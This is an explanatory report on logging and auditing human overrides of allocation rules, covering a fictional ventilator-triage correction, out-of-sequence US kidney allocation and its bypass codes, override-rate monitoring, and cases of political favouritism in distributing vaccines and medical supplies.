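Mrs Hall's doctor calls at 02:00 and says her score includes 4 points for creatinine, but she has had kidney disease for years. This is a specific fact that someone can check, so the officer logs the request, holds the ventilator, and then calls the next officer on the rota, who took no part in the original scoring.

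By 02:12 the relief officer has read both patients' records. A clinic letter confirms the kidney disease, so Mrs Hall should have 2 points for creatinine and a total of 7, which puts her in the first tier. Mr Webb's score is correct. A nurse on the triage team repeats both calculations and gets the same results. At 02:15 the relief officer enters the reason:

> Patient 417 has chronic kidney disease (clinic letter, 12 March), which limits the creatinine score to 2 points, but the 01:50 score used 4. The correct total is 7, which is in the first tier. Patient 422's score was rechecked and is still 8, in the second tier. The free ventilator was reassigned from 422 to 417. Patient 417's doctor made the request, the relief triage officer decided it, and the triage nurse confirmed the decision.

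At 02:17 she telephones Mr Webb's doctor and gives him ten minutes to identify a mistake in Mr Webb's score or in the way she applied the rules. He tells her that Mr Webb is 38 and has two small children. Neither fact counts under the hospital's rules, so she records the objection and leaves the decision in place.

Mrs Hall goes on the ventilator at 02:30. Mr Webb stays on high-flow oxygen and is next in line within the second tier. His doctor tells his wife that he had been due to get the ventilator, that the hospital found a mistake in another patient's score, and that a committee will review the decision at noon. The doctor also gives her this in writing, with a number to call if she thinks something is wrong. If Mr Webb had already been on the ventilator when the request came in, the relief officer could not have moved it without the committee.

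Mr Webb dies at 05:40, before another ventilator becomes free.

At noon the triage committee reviews the case without either officer taking part. It asks whether the relief officer had the facts right, followed the rule and gave Mr Webb's doctor a fair chance to respond, and it concludes that she did. Mr Webb has died, but whether the correction was right does not depend on what happened to him or Mrs Hall afterwards. The committee then checks all the other patients with kidney disease and finds two more whose scores were calculated without the limit. One of them is in the wrong tier, and the officer on duty moves her immediately. The scoring form had no box for chronic kidney disease, so the hospital adds one that afternoon. In the evening, a committee member calls Mr Webb's wife to explain the findings and tells her that the hospital should have had the scores right before it promised him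 the ventilator.

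## Recording overrides and auditing them

The relief officer wrote down why she moved the ventilator, so the committee knew at noon which other scores to check. One note is easy to follow up, but a state with forty hospitals could collect thousands in a month, and someone has to sort them by reason, compare hospitals and identify the patients who lost their place in line.

American organ transplantation is the best place to study how overrides are recorded, because staff should record a code whenever they depart from the computed ranking of patients. Unlike in a pandemic, the shortage is permanent. The ranking also comes from fixed rules that committees wrote, rather than a model trained on data. But as in an emergency, staff have to decide quickly, and a skipped patient may die waiting. For several years, however, the codes gave very little information about why staff were skipping people.

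### From the match run to a skipped patient

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a partnership between the government and private organisations, writes the rules for allocating organs. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network. In 2024, surgeons transplanted 41,119 organs from deceased donors, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. More than 100,000 people were still waiting in May 2025, and about 13 people die each day while waiting.

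When an organ becomes available, a computer produces a match run, a numbered list of suitable patients. The ranking depends on medical urgency, distance and other rules, as HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* explains. For kidneys, waiting time counts most. An organ procurement organisation, one of 55 that recover organs from donors, then offers the organ to the first patient's transplant centre. The centre accepts or refuses on the patient's behalf, and if it refuses, the organisation moves on to the next patient.

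A kidney deteriorates while staff offer it down the list. If they fear that nobody will accept it in time, they may stop following the list and call a centre known for taking difficult organs. That centre can give the kidney to any of its patients, whatever their rank. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, note that the centres skipped may never learn that a kidney was available for their patients. Officials call this "allocation out of sequence", or AOOS. It is a single-case exception, because the rule stays the same for the next organ.

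The procurement organisation therefore uses discretion in choosing the centre, and the centre uses it in choosing the patient. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported that some hospitals had quietly made "hot lists" of the patients they preferred.

### Five codes and what they conceal

The procurement organisation is supposed to enter a bypass code for each patient it skips. Five codes indicate that an organ may have gone out of sequence. OPTN (2025) reviewed them in a letter to HRSA and found problems with all five. The table combines that review with Yu and colleagues' counts of each code in kidney match runs from 2020 to 2024. One kidney can account for many entries, since each skipped patient gets a separate entry.

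| Code | Stated reason | Entries | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 861 | Transport, distance or weather | 271,566 | Staff explain it in free text, which is hard to analyse |
| 862 | Urgent need to place the donor's organ | 3,675 | Same as 861 |
| 863 | An attempt to place the organ quickly, for example because operating-room time was short | 13,759,329 | Staff sometimes used it when 861 or 862 fitted better |
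| 887 | Quick placement through a special software workflow | Not counted | Only the software can enter it |
| 799 | "Other, specify" | 1,057,286 with wording that suggested skipping | Staff used it with no consistent logic |

Code 863 accounts for about 91% of the entries counted. It records that staff were trying to place the kidney quickly, but not why they thought they had to. Staff could use the same code for a kidney that twenty centres had refused and for one that a coordinator wanted to send to a favoured hospital. An auditor might be able to tell the two cases apart, but only by reading the written justifications.

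The catch-all code, 799, made the problem worse. In a letter of May 13, HRSA (2025) reported that 799 and two similar "other" codes appeared in about 10% of match runs at the start of 2021 and more than 30% a year later. An auditor who counted only codes 861 to 863 would have missed any skipping recorded under the "other" codes. Researchers had to search the free text for terms such as "expedited", "aggressive" and "open offer", including alternative spellings.

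The official descriptions of the four codes that staff can enter say the explanation will be shared with the skipped centres, which should have allowed those centres to challenge bad explanations. Yu and colleagues, however, describe a process with little standardisation or oversight. Patients were in a worse position because centres rarely told them where they were on the list, so they could not know if they had been passed over.

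### How many transplants went out of sequence

Procurement organisations skipped listed patients for 19% of deceased-donor transplants in 2024, six times as often as a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. That would be about 7,800 transplants. Justin Wilkerson, who chairs the OPTN group working on the problem, gives about 18% for 2024 and about 1% for 2019 in *AOOS Workgroup Update* (2025).

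Those figures cover all organs. For kidneys alone, Yu and colleagues counted 4,595 out-of-sequence transplants in 2024, or 22.6%. Counts also differ between studies of the same organ. For 2023, Yu and colleagues' data give 3,489 kidneys, while a study summarised in Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) found 2,927.

The total number of kidneys counted as out of sequence can rise or fall depending on the definition. Yu and colleagues count a kidney only if a bypass code appears earlier in the match run than the patient who received it. If two kidneys from one donor go to the patients at positions 30 and 150, and the first bypass code appears at position 100, only the kidney that went to position 150 counts as out of sequence.

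OPTN's definition instead treats any of the five codes as a sign of skipping. This is easier to apply, but code 799 also has innocent uses. For example, OPTN's March 2025 plan for tackling skipping describes an organisation that runs a second match for the same organ and enters 799 for patients whose centres had already refused it. Both definitions also miss some skipping. In one kind of open offer, centres enter refusals for the patients they pass over, and Yu and colleagues could not tell these from real refusals.

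In 2025, OPTN changed its definition of out-of-order allocation. The old definition counted only organs "offered, accepted, and transplanted" out of order. OPTN replaced "and" with "or" so that the count could include organs that staff offered out of order but nobody used. Under the old wording, every recorded case had ended in a transplant, so allocating out of order would have appeared to rescue every organ.

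### The federal response

On February 21, 2025, the US health secretary ordered OPTN to audit its "other, specify" codes, make its refusal codes more specific, define what counts as an offer, and show the public how often patients lost their chance at an organ. OPTN's plan allowed 14 to 19 months to revise the codes and train staff. HRSA (2025) replied on May 30 that the plan lacked urgency.

The same letter changed how OPTN reviewed cases. One of its committees was supposed to examine every out-of-sequence allocation, but there were far too many. HRSA told the committee to look for patterns in each organisation's record and consider them alongside complaints about particular cases. This is a sensible approach for any auditor with thousands of overrides, provided individual complaints still get an answer.

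HRSA launched a public dashboard on August 27, which put the share of organs allocated out of sequence in June 2025 at 15.2%. The agency also began sending compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

In January 2026, Wilkerson's group presented three sets of proposals to OPTN's board (OPTN, 2026). Every valid offer would go through OPTN's electronic systems, carry a time stamp and relate to a specific donor and candidate. Kidneys that are hard to place would get a standard fast route with time limits, and auditors would check allocations routinely. By April, early data indicated that skipping had fallen since 2025, though the minutes of that month's meeting include no percentage (OPTN, 2026). Some of the proposals were on hold because they depended on new technology or further review.

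If the fast route comes into use, the rate will probably fall again even if staff behave as before, because the rules will then allow some of what now counts as skipping. Better recording of offers could raise it. Anyone comparing figures from before and after these changes would need to recalculate the older ones under the new definition.

### Does skipping save organs?

Federal regulations let a transplant programme give an organ that would otherwise go unused to any medically suitable patient. OPTN argued in its letter on definitions that skipping patients is therefore sometimes legitimate. The health department reads the exception more narrowly. In its view, if a kidney arrives and the intended recipient is too ill for surgery, the hospital may give it to someone else, but a procurement organisation may not skip patients in advance because it expects problems.

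Supporters of skipping think the standard process wastes organs. *Fixing a Mismatch*, a proposal to match kidneys to patients by age, describes surgeons waiting hours while offers go to distant centres that eventually decline, leaving a kidney that may be unusable. It argues for writing local, faster placement of older kidneys into the rules instead, but defends proper use of skipping in the meantime. An OPTN committee also blamed the allocation system, which it thought could not cope with the growing number of complicated donors.

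Officials reply that discards rose as skipping increased, an argument OPTN makes in *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, its public explanation of the issue. In *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025), AOPO, the procurement organisations' own trade association, counted 9,266 kidneys that were recovered but not transplanted in 2024, an increase of 83% in five years.

This is weak evidence that skipping doesn't work. If organisations recover more kidneys from older and sicker donors, both discards and rescue attempts will rise, and discards might have risen more without the rescues. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher, told CU Anschutz that the organisations had a reason to recover such kidneys because a new federal regulation judged them on their donation and transplant rates. A larger allocation area for kidneys, introduced in March 2021, had also made placement more complicated.

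Yu and colleagues found a better test, which compares two kidneys from the same donor. Most donors give two kidneys of similar quality, so if one goes to a patient in sequence, it is harder to argue that the donor's poor health forced staff to skip patients for the other. Between 2020 and 2024, 4,313 pairs had one kidney transplanted in sequence and the other out of sequence. These pairs accounted for 38% of all kidneys transplanted out of sequence.

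| | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney from the same donor placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of the recipient | 9 | 462 |
| Median time in cold storage | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |
| Median distance travelled (nautical miles) | 122 | 164 |
| Median time on dialysis, among recipients who had dialysis | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
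| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |

Staff also stopped following the list much earlier. For these pairs, the median position of the first skipped patient fell from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024, although a common definition of a hard-to-place kidney requires refusals for at least the first 100 patients. If staff mainly wanted to find a willing centre, they could have started with the one that had just accepted the other kidney, but only 15% of the second kidneys went there in 2024.

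The patients who were moved ahead on the waiting list did about as well after surgery as those who received the donor's other kidney. That is reassuring for them, but it does not justify passing over people who had waited longer.

The study has two important gaps. It includes only transplanted kidneys, so it cannot show how many of the second kidneys would have gone to waste if staff had kept to the list. One kidney may also have had an injury that the other did not, and a centre that accepted one risky kidney might not have wanted two, but these explanations do not easily account for the fall from position 393 to position 28. One of the researchers, Sumit Mohan, is a prominent critic of the practice. In a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he said of those responsible, "They are making a mockery of the allocation system." Despite his views, the pairing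 makes the comparison fairly robust.

### Discards after the crackdown

If skipping had been rescuing large numbers of kidneys, discards should have risen when it declined. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, compared the year to October 2024 with the following year. Their data show that the opposite happened:

| | November 2023 to October 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
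|---|---|---|
| Kidneys recovered | 29,937 | 28,746 |
| Kidneys transplanted | 20,854 | 20,699 |
| Share not used | 30.3% | 28.0% |
| Kidneys allocated out of sequence | 20.2% | 16.8% |

The fall in skipping came entirely from the better kidneys. For kidneys with the worst quality scores, which were the most likely to be discarded, staff skipped patients about as often as before (29.6%, then 30.7%), and surgeons used a larger share of these kidneys (33.4%, up from 29.6%). This is consistent with much of the skipping for good and average kidneys having been unnecessary, but we can't tell from it what would happen if officials stopped skipping for the worst ones.

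Several other things changed at the same time. The study was designed to examine a new quality score, which OPTN introduced at the end of October 2024, and that score moved many kidneys from one category to another. The second year also includes almost four months before the health secretary's directive. Deceased-donor donations fell in 2025, and HealthDay (2026) reported that experts suspected a loss of public trust after alarming reports about the treatment of some donors. If organisations recovered fewer poor kidneys as a result, the share used would rise even if placement had not improved. (Reed, one of the researchers, sits on OPTN's board.)

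On this evidence, organisations probably did not need to skip patients for a fifth of kidneys. A fast route restricted to the worst kidneys, with criteria set in advance, would keep most of whatever benefit skipping has. It would also replace thousands of unexplained exceptions with a rule that patients can read.

### Answers that changed afterwards

A log can have no missing entries and still be inaccurate. On December 2, 2025, HRSA (2025) wrote to OPTN about a problem that Mid-America Transplant, a procurement organisation, had reported. In some "open offers", a centre accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient. The procurement organisation typically then changes the first patient's recorded "yes" to a "no".

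Suppose a centre accepts a kidney for Ms Ortiz, who is at position 12, and then transplants it into Mr Lane, at position 60. After the change, the record shows that the centre refused the kidney for Ms Ortiz. An auditor would find no sign that the centre had accepted it for her, that nobody had made Mr Lane a proper offer, or that the centre had chosen between them.

HRSA also found refusals that later became acceptances, and refusals and acceptances that later became bypasses. The final match-run data keep only the latest answer for each patient, so researchers who use them cannot see these changes. Procurement organisations have 30 days to complete the record. OPTN warned in its plan that the system lacked reliable time stamps for events around the organ's recovery.

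Some of these edits may have been honest attempts to make the paperwork match what happened to the organ, but they removed the record of the decision that an auditor most needed to see.

### Patients who could never receive an offer

Other decisions never reach the override log because they take effect before the algorithm produces its ranking. On October 7, 2025, HRSA learned that a transplant centre had found four heart patients whose records were set to accept only donors aged 98 or 99. The computer had left these patients off every match run, so nobody needed to enter a bypass code.

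In a letter of December 18, HRSA (2025) reported that the same age limits had appeared in more than 700 active registrations at 16 centres during 2024 and 2025. A wider search of registrations as of September 1, 2025 found 104, at 32 centres, with limits on donor age, weight, height or body mass index that might block offers. One test was whether an adult would accept only donors under 30 kilograms.

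The practice began as an emergency measure in April 2020, when OPTN told centres they could use the 98-to-99 age range to stop offers to patients who should not have surgery during the pandemic. The patients kept their place and continued to build up waiting time. The advice stayed on OPTN's website until at least September 2024, and HRSA knew of no later guidance on whether centres could still do this.

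Centres told an earlier OPTN investigation that they had set the limits deliberately so that patients who were temporarily too ill for a transplant would not lose waiting time. This depended on somebody remembering to change the limits back. At one centre, two patients stayed blocked for longer than intended after a member of staff went on leave.

HRSA asked OPTN to create a policy for such patients and to add warnings or hard limits to the software, which already supported both. A hospital rationing ventilators could have the same problem if staff marked a patient "not for ventilation" during a bad night and forgot to remove the mark. Every setting that excludes a patient should have a reason and an expiry date, and a weekly search should list everyone who has had no chance of an offer.

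People can also change the data that determine a patient's rank. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that transplant centres can manipulate the American heart ranking's six urgency tiers through their use of medical devices. A check for skipped patients doesn't detect this, because the organ still goes to the patient at the top of the list.

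### The minimum override record

These failures suggest what an institution needs to record. The table shows the seven fields completed for the fictional ventilator decision, in which a relief triage officer corrected the score of Mrs Hall (patient 417) and Mr Webb (patient 422) lost his place.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 422 first with a score of 8, 417 second with a score of 9; tie in second tier settled by lottery | Preserves the ranking as it was before anyone changed it |
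| Model version | Scoring form 3, New York tiers | Shows whether overrides rose after the rule or software changed |
| Decision | Ventilator to 417 at 02:15 | Separates the override from what staff did later |
| Person | Relief triage officer; 417's doctor asked, triage nurse confirmed | Lets reviewers question the right people and check for conflicts |
| Reason | Wrong input: kidney disease limit missing (clinic letter, 12 March) | Gives a category to count and a fact to check |
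| Who lost priority | 422 | Makes the cost of the override visible |
| Outcome | 417 on ventilator at 02:30, survival to be added; 422 died at 05:40 | Allows later study of both patients |

The software should fill in the recommendation, version and time automatically, so that at night the officer only has to enter the decision, the reason and the names. Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. If the facts change, staff add a second entry with its own time, and the first remains visible. Ms Ortiz's record would then show an acceptance at one time and a transfer to Mr Lane at another.

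Reason codes should describe the cause of an override, not the action taken. "Wrong input", "patient's condition changed", "equipment failed" and "transport delayed" are useful categories, but "expedited" is not, because it doesn't explain why staff hurried. Some cases will not fit, so the list needs an "other" code. A second person should read those entries every week and move each to a proper category or propose a new one. If more than about 5% stay under "other", the list probably needs revising. That threshold is a judgement, but 30% is clearly too many.

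Institutions are most likely to omit the field for who lost priority. When a decision moves vaccine between counties, the department can name the county that receives less. For a ventilator, the person who loses priority is usually the next patient in line. For organs, hundreds of people may lose priority, and the record can list the range of positions and the centres involved. Research on livers, which ConsultantLive reported from a 2025 conference, found that skipping favoured a small group of centres at the expense of those passed over, a pattern that could not have been found from a list of recipients alone.

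The institution also has to keep records of recommendations that staff followed, override requests that it refused, and changes to inputs and exclusion settings. It needs the followed recommendations to calculate an override rate, and the record of changes to find overrides that nobody declared.

### Measures to compute from the log

HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* is a useful template. It covers a year of allocations by an invented procurement organisation and compares them with those of other organisations. A health department could calculate similar measures:

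- The override rate, which is overrides divided by all recommendations in the same period and category, for each site and decision-maker.
- The share of overrides under each reason code, especially "other".
- The number of patients in each site and group who gained priority, and the number who lost it.
- How far down the ranking staff went before they first skipped someone.
- What happened to the patients on both sides of each override, and how much of the supply went unused.

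Another measure is whether a few recipients get most of the benefit. In HRSA's sample, one hospital receives 2.7% of all the organisation's organs but 6.4% of those allocated out of sequence, or 2.4 times its usual share. About 10 of the hospital's 23 organs (about 43%) were allocated out of sequence, compared with 18% for the organisation as a whole. This difference is a reason to ask questions, but 10 is a small number, and the hospital may simply accept organs that others refuse.

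The sample report understates waste, which matters for the wastage dispute, because its data leave out organs that staff offered repeatedly but nobody accepted. With those organs excluded, it shows three unused organs among the 710 allocated in sequence and none among the 156 allocated out of sequence. A vaccine dashboard that omitted expired doses would understate waste in the same way.

HRSA does not publish its reports on individual organisations, because a report covering only one liver transplant in a month could identify the patient. A state could publish regional rates and give the detailed records to its review panel. The state would also need to work faster than HRSA, whose reports run a month behind because organisations have 30 days to enter their codes. In the model state plan, the allocation committee reviews shipment exceptions every week, so staff would have to complete each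 entry within a day.

### A steady total that hides one hospital

Suppose four hospitals use the same algorithm to allocate an antiviral drug. In April, each overrides 6% of its recommendations. In May, three of them override less often and the smallest one much more:

| Hospital | Recommendations each month | Overrides in April | Overrides in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 24 (6%) | 18 (4.5%) |
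| East | 300 | 18 (6%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| South | 200 | 12 (6%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| West | 100 | 6 (6%) | 20 (20%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 60 (6%) |

A dashboard with only the state total would show no change, although West's rate had more than tripled. That increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. If West's true rate were still 6% and its decisions were independent, it would have 20 or more overrides in fewer than one month in 100,000.

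Smoothing the figures can also hide the rise. HRSA's template plots a weighted average that takes 20% of the current month's rate and 80% of the previous average. If West's average was 6% in April and its rate was 20% in May, its May average would be only 8.8% (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 6%). The template plots the raw monthly rate alongside the average, and a health department should do the same.

A high override rate is much weaker evidence at a very small site. A hospital with 10 recommendations and a true rate of 6% would have two or more overrides about 12% of the time. If 40 such hospitals reported each month, about five a month would reach 20% or more by chance. The department could reduce false alarms by combining several months of data for small sites, or by basing the alert on how unlikely the count is.

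An alert should prompt someone to read the entries. If 15 of West's 20 overrides are coded as wrong inputs and began when its laboratory changed the units on a blood test, the officers were right and the data officer needs to fix the software. If 15 are coded as "other" and moved the drug to patients of one clinic, the review panel should question the people who approved them and contact the doctors of the patients who lost their courses. Testing for a partisan pattern would require more data, such as how each area voted.

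The drop at the other three hospitals may mean that staff had fewer reasons to disagree with the algorithm in May, or that they were too busy to check it.

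## Telling legitimate political choices from political pressure

An override log can show that one party's districts received most of the exceptions, but it rarely shows why. The official who approved them may have been carrying out a policy that voters chose, or helping friends. A health department needs a way to tell these apart that doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives.

### The case for and against political overrides

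Elected officials have a good claim to make the value choices that data cannot settle, because voters can remove them. Campbell and colleagues note that emergency decisions may move up to governors because governors are politically responsible for the outcome. It would be odd to hold a governor responsible for a choice she was not allowed to make.

Allocation choices are still political when experts make them. Drawing on WHO's handling of swine flu and Ebola, Heath (2016) argues in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* that expert bodies are badly suited to the political decisions a crisis requires, and often produce decisions they can justify neither scientifically nor politically. A vaccine committee that puts teachers ahead of the elderly, for example, is making a value choice, and voters cannot remove its members.

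The case against political overrides is that officials gain more from helping some people than others. Suppose a governor takes 20 doses from each of 50 counties and gives all 1,000 to another county that supports her. Voters there will notice and may reward her at the next election, while voters in the other 50 probably won't notice the loss. She also has a reason to help people who are getting television coverage that week.

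Something like this may have happened with American medical supplies in 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was distributing scarce masks and ventilators. FEMA says experts combined federal data, at first every 96 hours, to find the areas with the most urgent needs. *Calling Trump*, an Associated Press report reprinted by Fox Business, found that people with political connections could sometimes get around this process. President Trump heard from friends that New York City's public hospitals were running low, and the city soon got a month's worth of N95 masks. Lee Zeldin, a Republican congressman, tweeted that Suffolk County had run out of protective equipment. Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, called him within minutes, and the federal government delivered 250,000 N95 masks days later.

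Both places badly needed the masks, and New York's nurses had been saying so for weeks. But a county that needed them just as much and had no well-connected congressman had to wait its turn. The White House called it "outrageous" to suggest that politics had influenced the deliveries.

### Five tests

The case for political overrides concerns choices of values, which an official can state as general rules and defend in public. The case against them is strongest when she knows who will benefit and stands to gain from it. This suggests five tests:

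- **Legal authority.** The law or the plan gives this decision to this official. A governor who may veto a rule change does not thereby have the power to redirect a shipment.
- **A general rule.** The decision covers everyone who meets a stated description. "Counties with more than 300 cases per 100,000 people" is a rule, but "my county" is not.
- **Publishable reasons.** The official can publish her real reason, and the people who lose out can recognise it as relevant.
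- **Decided before the winners are known.** She commits to the rule before she sees which patients or places it will favour.
- **No personal or party interest.** Neither she, her family, her donors nor her party stands to gain from this particular choice.

A decision that fails the authority test is illegitimate, however good the reason. The other tests are matters of degree. An official usually knows her state well enough to guess which counties a rule will favour, so she can rarely meet the fourth test perfectly. She can come close by choosing the rule before the week's case numbers arrive.

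The test of interest also needs care, because a party that promised to help poor districts will send more doses to its own voters if those districts voted for it. The party is keeping its promise if it does this through a published rule that also covers poor districts held by the opposition, and voters elsewhere can punish it for that choice. If it instead makes exceptions for named sites, those voters may never find out.

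These tests apply to value choices. If a clinic's freezer fails, an exception for it benefits only that clinic, but a colleague can check that the freezer failed, so nobody needs to turn the exception into a general rule first.

### Vaccines for officials and their friends

The facts of the Peruvian case are largely established. In October 2020, President Martín Vizcarra received two doses of a vaccine from the Chinese company Sinopharm while universities were still testing it in a clinical trial. According to Scientific American, he was not part of the trial, although he said he had volunteered for it. In February 2021, Francisco Sagasti, by then president, confirmed that 487 people, including the ministers of health and foreign affairs, had used their position to get vaccinated outside the trial (Andina, *Peru's President confirms 487 got vaccinated outside trials, including public officials*).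 The doses were additional to those for the trial, so nobody had to drop out of it, but health workers could have used them. An official commission recommended sending its findings to the Attorney General, who would decide whether to bring charges (Andina, *Peru's PM receives irregular COVID-19 vaccination report*).

Argentina's case over early vaccinations is still before the courts. El Cronista reports that investigators looked at about 70 officials and people close to the government who were vaccinated early at a hospital and at the health ministry. The health minister, Ginés González García, resigned. A judge shelved part of the case because no Argentine law made it a crime for an official to give somebody special treatment, but an appeal court reopened it. The appeal court also upheld charges of abuse of authority and embezzlement against González García, according to La Voz de San Justo.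 He died in 2024 without being convicted.

By August 2026, the case against the officials who authorised the vaccinations had gone to trial, according to La Nación's *Por el “vacunatorio VIP” piden indagar a Eduardo y Chiche Duhalde*. That month the judge summoned people who had received the vaccine, including former president Eduardo Duhalde and the journalist Horacio Verbitsky, though a summons does not establish guilt. La Voz de San Justo's *Vacunatorio VIP* reports that the hearings ran from October 2 to December 9. The judge's first ruling shows that favouritism can be obviously unfair without clearly being a crime, so a health department that wants to forbid it should have its own rule and penalties.

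Officials in Manatee County, Florida, narrowed a fair procedure for allocating vaccines. The county drew names at random from a register of people waiting for a dose. In February 2021, the state opened a temporary site with 3,000 doses at Lakewood Ranch, a wealthy planned community, and only residents of two ZIP codes could use it. Vanessa Baugh, who chaired the county commission, had chosen the ZIP codes after speaking to the community's developer. She also sent staff a short list of people to include, among them herself and the developer.

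Baugh apologised and later admitted, in a settlement with Florida's ethics commission, that she had misused her position. Governor Ron DeSantis defended the site as a way to reach many elderly people, and said he could send the doses to another county if Manatee did not want them. Critics alleged that he had picked the area to please donors, but this remains unproved.

An official who knows where her friends live can write a rule that looks general but fits them, such as "residents of these two ZIP codes aged 65 or over." It therefore matters whether she chose the rule before she knew who would benefit. A better rule would have ranked all the county's ZIP codes by the number of unvaccinated elderly people and taken the top two.

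### Colorado's 100 ventilators

On March 28, 2020, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked the federal government for 10,000 ventilators. The state also ordered 500 itself, but the order fell through because FEMA bought the machines, according to CPR News' *After Feds Grab Colorado Order Of 500 Ventilators* (2020). On April 7, Republican senator Cory Gardner raised the shortage in a phone call with President Trump. The next day, the president tweeted that he was sending Colorado 100 ventilators at Gardner's request. Colorado Politics (2020) reports that they reached 11 hospitals eight days after the pledge.

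Gardner faced a difficult re-election that November, and Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman, accused President Trump of "playing politics with public health". Trump had already said he wanted governors to be "appreciative". Arizona also got 100 ventilators after an appeal from Martha McSally, another Republican senator at risk of losing her seat.

The president's tweet shows that he credited Senator Gardner's request, but not that Colorado got ventilators ahead of a needier state or that it would have received none without Gardner. CPR News gives North Carolina as a counterexample. It was a swing state with a vulnerable Republican senator, and it received far less than it had asked for.

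An auditor would need to know Colorado's place in FEMA's ranking on April 7. If the state was near the top, the shipment followed the data and the tweet gave a politician credit for it, but if it was near the bottom, the senator's call probably caused the shipment. Sen. Warren's office (2020) published a letter asking two inspectors general to investigate how federal agencies had distributed supplies. FEMA had a documented process for allocating ventilators but no similar one for protective equipment, and its request system contained unreliable data, so checking how masks were allocated would have been even harder.

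Even if Colorado was first in line, announcing the shipment as a favour did some harm, because it gave every other governor reason to think that the way to get ventilators was to find a senator whom the president liked.

### Sarah Murnaghan's lungs

Publicity can put pressure on officials who have nothing to gain personally. In 2013, Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was waiting in a Philadelphia hospital for a lung transplant. Under national rules, lungs from adult donors went to suitable patients aged 12 or over before younger children, however ill the children were. Few lungs from child donors became available. Her parents campaigned publicly, and members of Congress pressed the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, to step in. Sebelius refused to make an exception for one child but asked for a review of the rule.

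On June 5, a federal judge ordered Sebelius to stop applying the age limit to Sarah, and he soon did the same for another child at her hospital. On June 10, OPTN, the national transplant network, let any child under 12 ask an expert board for access to adult lungs on the same terms as adolescents. Sarah received adult lungs two days later. They failed, but she survived after a second transplant.

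The family had found a real problem, since a cut-off at age 12 ignored both urgency and size. But their campaign also put other patients at a disadvantage. Whoever was next in line for those lungs had no media coverage, and very little is publicly known about them.

Sebelius's refusal, though it looks cold, treated Sarah the same as children whose parents could not organise a campaign. The argument against waiting for a normal review is that it takes months and Sarah had weeks. OPTN changed its rule only five days after the first court order, so a fast rule change for everyone can sometimes replace an exception for one person.

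A hospital or health department facing a publicity campaign for one patient could first check whether the patient's score contains a mistake. It could then search its records for every patient in the same position and decide within days on a rule for all of them. The press office should have no part in the decision. The review takes staff away from other work, and a patient may die waiting for the decision, but the same rule then applies to patients without publicity.

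### The CDC's booster decision

In September 2021, Rochelle Walensky, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), openly overruled her expert advisory committee on one point. The committee had voted nine to six against recommending a Pfizer booster for people under 65 whose work or living conditions exposed them to infection. Walensky recommended allowing them a booster and accepted the rest of the committee's advice. She was overruling a committee rather than an algorithm, and the United States was no longer short of vaccine.

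She published her reasons within hours. The Food and Drug Administration had authorised boosters for the same group, and she argued that under uncertainty her agency should take the action it expected to do the most good. The committee had debated and voted in public, so anyone could compare her reasons with its objections.

There was some reason to suspect political pressure. In August, the White House had announced a plan to offer boosters to all adults from late September, so refusing them would have embarrassed the administration. But Walensky allowed boosters for a narrower group than the White House had wanted, and defined that group by exposure to the virus. People can think her decision was wrong without believing she made it as a political favour.

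| Decision | Legal authority | General rule | Publishable reason | Decided before winners known | Free of personal or party interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru's secret vaccinations | No | No | No | No | No |
| Argentina's early vaccinations | Before the courts | No | None established | No | Before the courts |
| Manatee County site | Yes for the site, no for the list | In form only | For the site, its elderly residents | No | No, the commission chair was on the list |
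| Colorado's ventilators | Yes | No | Need was, but the tweet credited a senator | No | Doubtful |
| Court order for Sarah Murnaghan | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| OPTN's route for all children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| CDC booster decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

### Masks and ventilators across the states

Individual cases attract attention because they look bad, so they are weak evidence of how common favouritism is. The available counts of American medical supplies in 2020 show no clear partisan pattern. The Cato Institute cites a Washington Post review of ventilators, surgical masks and N95 respirators that found no apparent favouritism towards Republican or Democratic states.

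The Associated Press reached a similar result for protective equipment, although the differences between states were large. By mid-May, Alaska had received 1,580 items per COVID-19 case and Massachusetts 36, according to WBUR's *As Coronavirus Cases Surged Here, FEMA Gave Mass. Least PPE Per Case* (2020). Vermont and Hawaii, which vote Democratic, did as well as Alaska and Montana, which vote Republican, so the low figure for Massachusetts does not by itself show political retaliation. FEMA said it had at first divided supplies by population, using the 2010 census, and had distributed later deliveries "evenly".

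A population formula gives a state with few cases a lot per case, whoever governs it. Massachusetts was treated badly, probably because the rule was poor. But these simple comparisons of totals could easily have missed a few hundred ventilators sent as favours.

### Presidents and the disaster threshold

Disaster relief offers much better evidence, because FEMA calculates a recommendation and the president can override it. FEMA estimates the cost of repairing public property after a storm or flood and compares it with a threshold based on the state's population. Frank (2026) reviewed records back to 2007 for *It's three times harder for blue states to get disaster funding* and reports that every president from George W. Bush to Joe Biden approved every request for this type of aid that met the threshold.

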